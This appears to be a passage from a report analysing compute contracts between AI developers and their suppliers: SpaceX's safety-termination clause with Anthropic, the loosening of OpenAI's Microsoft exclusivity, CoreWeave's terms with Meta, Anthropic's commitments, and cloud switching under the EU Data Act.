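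The rent creates the opposite problem, because SpaceX would have to give up about $3.1 billion a month to act if Claude became dangerous. Evaluators face a similar conflict when the developer pays them, but the sums are thousands of times smaller. SpaceX might therefore be too slow to use the clause against a real danger, and too ready to use it, or hint at it, in a commercial dispute. Even a hint could influence Anthropic, because a company that might lose its computers over Musk's idea of harm has a reason to avoid annoying him, for instance when it decides how Claude should answer questions about him or about politics.

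A better clause would list specific events, such as a model attacking outside systems while its developer refuses to stop it, and let an independent panel, not SpaceX, decide whether one had occurred. SpaceX could immediately suspend the workload involved, but could suspend the rest only if Anthropic failed to fix the problem. The contract could also bar SpaceX from using the reclaimed chips for Grok until the panel had ruled. That would remove much of the benefit of a false accusation, and SpaceX would lose little if safety were its only reason for acting.

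## OpenAI and Microsoft: ending dependence on one compute provider

Anthropic will be able to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice. OpenAI started from a much weaker position, because from 2019 it had to get all its cloud computing from Microsoft. The terms had to change three times, in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, before OpenAI could buy and sell on any cloud.

### Supplier, investor and licensee

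In 2019 OpenAI was in effect a research lab that needed money and computers, according to *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' cloud deals by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its Azure service. It also sold OpenAI's models to business customers and built them into its own products.

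Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, so it gained when OpenAI grew. It also supplied OpenAI's compute, and gained when OpenAI had no other provider. It competed with OpenAI for the same customers because it resold OpenAI's models.

The partnership also came to include an "AGI clause", which would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. This meant a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The clause gave OpenAI a possible way out, but nobody could say exactly when it would apply.

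### Three changes of terms

| Date | Who could supply OpenAI | Where OpenAI could sell | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Microsoft only | Azure | Exclusivity |
| 21 January 2025 | Others, if Microsoft declined | API on Azure only | A large new Azure order |
| 28 October 2025 | Anyone | API on Azure only, most other products anywhere | A $250 billion order and a longer licence |
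| 27 April 2026 | Anyone | Anywhere, but on Azure first | An end to the AGI clause and to its payments to OpenAI |

(The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.)

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was replacing its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. It also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The change allowed Stargate to go ahead, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others that the companies announced the same day, as GeekWire reported.

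That October, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft would lose its right of first refusal. Microsoft also backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and held about 27% of it afterwards. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

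In April 2026, Microsoft gave up the rest of its exclusivity (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, but must launch each one on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what the product needs. Read literally, the exception applies only if both conditions are met, so OpenAI might have to wait if Microsoft could not yet support a product but wanted to. Index.vn points out that the announcement does not define "first". A six-month head start for Azure could cost OpenAI a lot of business, though one day would hardly matter.

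### How a right of first refusal discourages rivals

A right of first refusal normally lets its holder take a deal on the terms a rival has offered. Under Microsoft's right, OpenAI could use another cloud if Microsoft refused to sell it more capacity, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI's Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity*. The companies did not publish the details, such as whether Microsoft had to match a rival's price or how long it had to decide.

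Rivals have less reason to bid against such a right, because preparing an offer costs money. Suppose a rival must spend $20 million on engineering and on reserving land and power before it can make a serious bid, and that winning the contract would bring it a profit of $100 million before that expense. With a 40% chance of winning an open contest, it can expect to gain $20 million. Now suppose Microsoft would match three out of every four bids that would otherwise win. The rival's chance falls to 10% and it can expect to lose $10 million, so it doesn't bid. The customer then has no competing offer to show Microsoft, so Microsoft can charge more.

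A rival also has reason to worry when Microsoft doesn't match its bid. Microsoft knows what it costs to run a data centre, so it will tend to match a profitable price and let the rival have an unprofitable one. A careful rival therefore adds a safety margin to its price, which makes its bid less useful to the customer.

Both effects depend on Microsoft having capacity to sell. If it has none, it must turn down profitable deals too, and rivals can bid with more confidence. This probably happened in 2025. OpenAI signed three contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave while the right was in force, and agreed with Google that summer to run services on its cloud. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its 29 April earnings call that it expected its capacity shortage to last at least through 2026. The right would have hurt OpenAI more in a glut of capacity, when Microsoft could have matched every attractive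 offer.

### CoreWeave and the other suppliers

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips. Its first contract with OpenAI, in March 2025, was worth up to $11.9 billion over five years. CoreWeave (2025) announced additions of up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, which raised the maximum to about $22.4 billion. The September contract was for training OpenAI's most advanced models, so OpenAI was using CoreWeave for more than overflow.

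Buying in stages gave OpenAI some influence over CoreWeave, even without a known right to end the contracts early, because a supplier that hopes for another order in a few months has a reason to perform well on the current one. The phrase "up to" suggests that OpenAI might pay less than the headline figures, but CoreWeave's announcement gives no minimum payment or exit terms.

OpenAI also reportedly received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares, according to ITPro's *OpenAI inks $12bn CoreWeave deal in latest move away from Microsoft*. The shares work partly like a 3% discount on the first contract. If OpenAI left and CoreWeave's share price fell as a result, OpenAI's own shares would lose value.

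OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras ties shares to purchases more directly. According to Claw Times, OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing by 2028, with options on another 1.25 gigawatts by 2030. It has warrants (rights to acquire shares) that vest in full only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts, so it would give up some of the shares if it declined the options.

Oracle and Amazon are much larger suppliers. BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test* puts OpenAI's commitment to Oracle at $300 billion. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, reports that the commitment requires OpenAI to pay $60 billion a year from 2027. Index.vn reports that OpenAI had a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026.

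| Supplier | Size | Length | Known exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion, plus earlier orders | Not published | None |
| Oracle | $300 billion | About five years at $60 billion a year | None |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Eight years for the latest $100 billion | None |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Five years for the first contract | None |
| Google | Not published | Not published | None |
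| Cerebras | 750 megawatts | 2026 to 2028 | Can decline a further 1.25 gigawatts |

The last column is mostly empty, partly because OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially and has postponed its share sale, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes. PitchBook describes the contracts as multi-year commitments that do not shrink if revenue falls, so some may be take-or-pay.

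The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* put OpenAI's total purchase commitments at around $665 billion, while PitchBook counted over $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations. PitchBook's figure includes obligations to chip suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why Microsoft agreed

In 2025, OpenAI could not credibly threaten to leave Microsoft, because its contract ran to 2030 and probably no other provider had enough spare capacity to take over all its work. OpenAI's leverage came mainly from Microsoft's other two roles.

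Microsoft's investment gave it a reason to let OpenAI grow elsewhere when Azure was full. OpenAI was also a very large customer, bringing Microsoft $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales (Microsoft, 2026). That was only 7% of Microsoft's total revenue, but OpenAI provides most of its AI revenue, according to an estimate by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft could survive a break with OpenAI, but its AI business would probably be much smaller.

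The AGI clause was a risk to Microsoft as a licensee. The October panel made it harder for OpenAI to use the clause as a bargaining tactic, but did not remove the risk. In *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times, a person familiar with Microsoft's position said "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do.

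The April deal also appealed to Microsoft for other reasons. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, emphasised that Microsoft would have a leading model royalty-free until 2032, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*. Exclusivity had also become less valuable to Microsoft, which was developing its own models and using Anthropic's in its office software.

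OpenAI had applied pressure too. At one point it considered asking competition regulators to help it break the contract, according to the Bulgarian report *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI* (Investor.bg). In February 2026 it agreed to distribute Frontier, its product for managing AI agents, through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft considered suing for breach of contract but did not. A lawsuit would have endangered Amazon's investment, which raised the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

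OpenAI wanted customers and investors as well as computing power. Many large companies already buy their software through Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited its ability to reach business customers. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had warned prospective investors that Microsoft supplied a substantial part of its financing and computing (quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*). Investors are likely to pay more for a company that doesn't depend on one supplier.

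### What OpenAI paid for its release

The $250 billion order is the largest item, but OpenAI needed the computing anyway, so only part of it is an extra cost. If Azure turned out to be 5% more expensive than the alternatives, for example, the extra cost would be about $12.5 billion. OpenAI also gave up the option of buying less if demand was lower than expected. At the rate OpenAI paid Microsoft last year, spending $250 billion would take more than ten years, so OpenAI must be planning to buy far more each year.

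Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft and OpenAI settled with an end-of-year deadline approaching, and OpenAI needed to complete its restructuring. The deadline helped Microsoft in those talks, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and was therefore in a poor position to bargain over computing.

In April OpenAI also agreed to keep paying Microsoft 20% of its product revenue, including revenue from sales on rival clouds, up to a cap whose size is secret. If it sells $10 billion of services through Amazon, for example, it owes Microsoft $2 billion. OpenAI owes the same share on its own sales through Azure, so the payment does not discourage it from moving sales to Amazon. But OpenAI now gets no share of the revenue when Microsoft resells its models, so it has a reason to steer customers away from Microsoft.

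### Do several suppliers give OpenAI a real choice?

OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft alone for compute. Microsoft accounts for about 35% of the $710 billion in commitments to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave listed above, and Oracle for 42%. These shares are rough because the contracts cover different periods and the total leaves out earlier Azure orders.

OpenAI might still be unable to replace any of its large suppliers. Its entire $22.4 billion commitment to CoreWeave would cover less than five months of the Oracle contract at $60 billion a year. The suppliers also use different chips. OpenAI plans to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that a model may perform worse after a move to a different type of chip. Moving work between Nvidia chips at CoreWeave and Azure should be easier, but a shortage of those chips could affect both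 suppliers at once.

Suppose a customer splits its computing equally among five providers and one of them fails. If each of the other four can supply 10% more than before, together they replace 8% of the customer's original total, leaving a shortfall of 12%. The customer could postpone some training and keep its products running, whereas with a single provider it would have lost all its computing.

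The customer would still hesitate to drop a provider for mediocre service, because it would suffer the same 12% shortfall. To replace the whole 20%, the other four providers would each need 25% more capacity available. They would be unlikely to leave that capacity idle during a shortage unless the customer paid for it, which would cost a company of OpenAI's size billions of dollars a year. Diversifying therefore protects OpenAI against a disaster more than it strengthens a threat to leave.

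OpenAI has more choice over new orders. It failed to agree terms with the data-centre company Nscale for a site in Norway and did not take it. Capacity reports that Microsoft then moved to take over the site. Nscale therefore probably lost little from OpenAI's refusal.

Anthropic did not give Amazon the kind of rights to its technology that OpenAI gave Microsoft, and it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner nevertheless think that both OpenAI and Anthropic have become hard to separate from their suppliers, because a company can renegotiate a licence but cannot negotiate away its reliance on particular hardware. OpenAI's experience supports the point about licences, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI can also move its work between suppliers, since it has mostly added capacity so far.

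Microsoft has also rented AI computing from another provider, Oracle, starting in 2023. In 2026 it declined to renew the contract and gradually switched the capacity off, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*. The chips were an older generation that no longer met Microsoft's needs. It could let the contract end because it was adding data centres of its own, including a gigawatt of capacity in the first quarter of 2026.

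OpenAI will get similar opportunities as its contracts expire. The first Cerebras phase ends in 2028, the first CoreWeave contract should end around 2030, and the latest Amazon commitment should end around 2034. Because the dates are spread out, OpenAI could drop one supplier at a time and replace only part of its computing, if another supplier had spare capacity.

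## Compute commitments the buyer cannot leave, and laws that ease switching

OpenAI and its suppliers have published very little about how either side could leave their compute contracts. The fullest public text of a large compute contract is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which they signed in December 2023 and CoreWeave later filed with the US securities regulator. Neither company can end it without a reason.

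The agreement sets general terms, and separate order forms fix the amounts and dates. In September 2025 Meta ordered up to $14.2 billion of capacity through December 2031, according to Converge Digest. A CoreWeave filing on Boardroom Alpha shows that Meta committed about $21 billion under a new order in March 2026.

### What Meta agreed with CoreWeave

Meta must pay what each order form specifies. It cannot withhold a payment to offset money CoreWeave owes it, so in a dispute it must pay first and argue afterwards. If Meta pays late, CoreWeave can give notice and then cut off access. If Meta pays late too often, CoreWeave can terminate without giving it another chance.

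CoreWeave promises that the service will largely work as its documentation describes and that security will not materially worsen. If it breaks either promise, Meta's only remedies are to terminate the contract and recover prepaid fees for the unused period. Meta cannot claim lost profits or the extra cost of buying from someone else. If Meta had $1 billion of service still to come and a rival charged 30% more, Meta would bear the $300 million difference. A US government agency could normally charge that difference to the contractor it dismissed.

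Cloud customers often receive service credits, which are discounts for downtime. If Meta gets any, the terms are probably in an exhibit on service levels, which the filing lists only by title. (The "Bulk Credits" in the main text are prepaid computing time.) Meta's March 2026 commitment depends on CoreWeave meeting requirements for delivery and availability, so Meta probably doesn't have to pay for machines that never arrive.

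| Who can end the contract, and why | Notice | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, if CoreWeave does not fix a material breach | Redacted | CoreWeave refunds unused prepaid fees |
| CoreWeave, if Meta does not fix a material breach | Redacted | Meta owes all remaining fees, less what CoreWeave earns by re-letting Meta's reserved servers |
| Meta, after a long failure outside CoreWeave's control | Redacted | Meta leaves at no cost and gets its prepaid fees back |
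| CoreWeave, if someone claims that a service infringes their rights | 30 days | CoreWeave refunds unused prepaid fees |
| Either, if a direct competitor takes over the other | Redacted | No specific term |

Meta could still try to leave by refusing to pay until CoreWeave terminated the contract. If $5 billion of fees remained and CoreWeave rented the servers to someone else for $4 billion, Meta would owe the $1 billion difference. Leaving would so cost Meta the least during a server shortage, when it would least want to leave. CoreWeave also doesn't promise to look for a new customer, and it could instead keep the contract in force and demand each payment.

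The main text gives Meta no right to audit CoreWeave. The nearest substitute is Meta's right to restrict CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave does not reasonably answer questions about privacy and security. CoreWeave can collect statistics on how Meta uses the service and use them internally, provided they do not identify Meta. At the end of the contract, Meta must export its own data, and CoreWeave has no duty to help a successor provider. Meta can probably manage because it has its own infrastructure engineers, but a small AI company on the same terms might struggle.

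CoreWeave redacted the caps on liability and most of the time limits, saying they were private and not material to investors. Outsiders can see that CoreWeave gets time to fix a breach, but not whether it gets ten days or six months.

### Why lenders want the buyer locked in

One clause shows how CoreWeave expects to pay for the chips. Meta cannot reasonably object if CoreWeave transfers the contract to an affiliate to finance an order, as long as the affiliate passes Meta's supplier checks. The affiliate can then borrow to buy the chips and repay the loan from Meta's fees. The lender therefore relies heavily on Meta's promise to pay.

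Suppose a provider borrows $8 billion of the $10 billion it spends on a data centre. A customer agrees to pay $3 billion a year for five years, and running the site costs $500 million a year. If the customer must pay whether or not it uses the chips, the provider will have $12.5 billion after running costs, enough to repay the loan with interest. If the customer can instead leave freely, does so after one year, and the next tenant pays half as much, the provider will have only $6.5 billion. That is $1.5 billion less than it borrowed, before interest, and few lenders would accept that risk.

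This argument rules out letting the buyer leave without paying, but the buyer could still leave for a fee. In the example, a fee of $1.5 billion plus interest would protect the lender, although the provider could still lose its own $2 billion. The argument is weaker for a provider with other income. SpaceX can let Anthropic leave on 90 days' notice partly because, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, it borrows on its own credit.

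Another company can take on some of the risk. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its own customers, under a $6.3 billion order that runs to April 2032 (Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*). Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips, has given lenders a guarantee for Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic does not pay, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

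If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, for example, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the remaining $13.75 billion would be uncovered. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's chips are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Lenders therefore have more reason to insist on a firm commitment when the chips are unusual, which makes it harder for a buyer to both stop depending on Nvidia and keep a right to leave the contract.

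Take-or-pay terms can protect lenders against a customer that no longer needs the chips without also protecting a provider whose chips fail. A contract could require full payment for capacity that works and nothing for capacity that does not, and lenders could judge the provider's competence before lending. Meta's March order seems to partly follow this approach, but the ban on withholding payments has the opposite effect.

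### Anthropic's $895 billion

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, running to 2045. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24%, was conditional or terminable.

That figure overstates Anthropic's freedom, because it includes commitments that may end because a supplier fails to deliver, as well as those Anthropic has a right to leave. Cape Fear Advisors' examples of supplier risk include Nscale, which has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and Lambda, another provider, where $34.9 billion of an order will lapse if Lambda does not secure its building. The flexibility also comes late, since only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 was conditional or terminable.

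An earlier draft of the prospectus gave the terms of the largest fixed commitments, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Known way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Material breach that Microsoft does not fix |
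| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in leases | Not given | Default by either side |

These four make up almost exactly the 80% of the draft's $518 billion that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion of its $110 billion minimum. Amazon would therefore lose nothing if Anthropic moved some of its work elsewhere because of mediocre service, unless the service were bad enough to count as a material breach.

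Many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Because Anthropic has to meet its long compute commitments with revenue from these shorter ones, it has begun offering lower prices to businesses that accept terms like those its providers want, namely non-cancelable contracts with minimum payments.

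The prospectus also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic. They could put their own computing needs first and learn about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If a contract caps damages and excludes lost profits, as CoreWeave's agreement with Meta does, a provider short of chips might find it cheaper to deliver late.

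These companies also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three, so a serious dispute over computing could also reduce Anthropic's sales. But Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and would lose money if it seriously harmed the company. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes and it has no board seat, so it cannot use its investment to overrule Anthropic in a dispute.

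### Leasing the building and the chips separately

A cloud contract normally bundles the building, power, chips and staff. Anthropic is trying to separate some of these through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips. It secures space early but waits to order chips until it knows more about its needs.

The order makes sense because buildings take longer to arrange than chips. Anthropic also has software that divides its work among its suppliers' different chips, so it could plausibly fill a building with any of them. If it leased a building for 15 years and chips for five years at a time, it could choose a chip supplier three times without moving. Each supplier would have to compete for the next term, much as in re-selection.

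Between those dates, Anthropic would have little more freedom than before. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except after a default, and Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. If Anthropic waits for better chips, it may have to pay for an empty building in the meantime.

Financing also restricts Anthropic's choice of chips. UA.News reports that Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments, and that Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to their own equipment. A cheaper or better chip may be less attractive if its maker will not lend Anthropic the money to lease it. Anthropic has said that selling shares to the public could give it more freedom to choose. The roughly $81 billion it raised in November would cover about 65% of the rent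 it owes under Anthropic Direct if it spent the money on nothing else.

### The European right to switch

In the European Union, the law gives cloud customers some of the exit terms that these contracts lack. The switching rules in the Data Act have applied since September 2025 and cover providers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026). The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* sets out the steps:

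1. The customer gives notice. The contract cannot require more than two months.
2. A transition follows, normally of up to 30 days. The provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help.
3. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and propose another period of up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs.
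4. The contract ends when the switch succeeds. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

A customer that gave two months' notice on 1 February 2027 would begin its transition on 1 April and normally finish by 1 May. If the provider justified the full seven months, the transition could last until 1 November.

Until 12 January 2027, EU rules let a cloud provider charge a customer who switches away only what the switch costs the provider. After that, the provider cannot charge for the switch at all, including for transferring the customer's data out. It can still charge normal fees while the service continues, and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early (Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). A customer that keeps using two clouds at once, as many large AI companies do, may also have to pay what it costs to move data between them.

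DLA Piper (2025) identifies two main exemptions. One covers services a provider has largely built for a single customer and does not offer widely, and the other covers services supplied for a limited testing period.

Lawyers disagree about whether a customer can use these rules to end a fixed-term contract early. A legal note on Mondaq interprets them as a right to terminate for convenience, whatever the contract's term. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the point as unsettled, since the customer may only have a right to move its data. The first interpretation fits the text better, because under the Act the contract ends once the switch is complete, and the Act separately mentions early termination penalties. A right only to move data would be of little use to a customer that still had to pay for servers it no longer used.

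A compromise text from the EU member states' negotiations would amend the law to expressly allow "proportionate" early termination penalties, which Deloitte Legal thinks the present law already permits. It would also exempt some contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, mainly those for services adapted to one customer and those with smaller providers. The new exemptions would not cover companies that rent out basic infrastructure, such as servers and chips. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still had to negotiate the final law with the other EU institutions.

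### Would the Data Act free a buyer of AI chips?

A provider might first argue that the Act does not apply. NORDIA Law notes that the Act covers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that can quickly grow or shrink. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta defines reserved capacity as the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing, which sounds like the opposite of a shared pool. A customer could reply that the provider runs the same cloud service for everyone and that a reservation only guarantees capacity on it. That reply would be weaker for chips that Anthropic leases in a building of its own.

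If the Act does apply, the ban on switching charges would save a large AI customer very little. Moving 10 million gigabytes at a hypothetical price of five cents per gigabyte would cost $500,000. The French cloud company OVHcloud, quoted in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, argues that software built around one provider's services and staff who know only that provider are greater obstacles. The Act requires infrastructure providers to take all reasonable measures to help a customer get equivalent results elsewhere (Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*), but the customer must still do much of the engineering.

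The size of the penalty matters far more, but neither the Act nor the compromise text gives a formula for a "proportionate" one. A reasonable measure would be the provider's loss: the remaining fees minus what a new tenant pays.

In this invented example, a customer pays $100 million a month and has 24 months left on its contract. A rival's better service would be worth an extra $10 million a month, and migrating would cost $90 million. The market rent has fallen to $60 million a month because of a glut.

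| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rival have spare chips? | No | Yes |
| Gain from better service | None available | $240 million |
| Saving on rent | None available | $960 million |
| Penalty | $0 | $960 million |
| Cost of migration | $90 million | $90 million |
| Result of leaving | No replacement | $150 million better off |

In the glut, the penalty cancels out what the customer would save on rent by leaving. Lower prices alone therefore give it no reason to leave, and the lender keeps the protection it needs. But the customer can still leave for better service, so its threat to leave is credible. If the penalty were all $2.4 billion of the remaining fees, leaving would make no sense.

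The formula in CoreWeave's agreement with Meta is close to this measure, but it applies only after the customer has breached the contract. It also makes the original customer cover the difference if a replacement customer pays less because the provider's service is poor. A fairer penalty would cover only the fall in market rates.

During the shortage, even a penalty of zero does not help customers switch, because the Act cannot create spare chips. The customer's right to extend the transition could help. The Act sets no maximum length, so a customer might give notice, keep its present chips while a rival builds capacity, and leave a year later. Providers would probably challenge a very long extension, and the customer would have to keep paying in the meantime.

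The extension would be less help to a customer whose provider wants to end the contract. The Act limits how much notice the customer must give, but its switching rules set no minimum notice for the provider. If SpaceX ended a contract with a European customer on 90 days' notice, the customer could ask to switch and then claim an extension, but it is unclear whether SpaceX would then have to keep the service running past the 90 days.

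A buyer could negotiate better terms than the Act guarantees, such as a penalty limited to the fall in market rents and a duty on the provider to look for a new tenant. Lenders would then bear some of the risk that the provider performs badly, so they might charge more. They would also have a reason to inspect the provider's work, and a provider that needs its next loan would find it hard to ignore the lenders.
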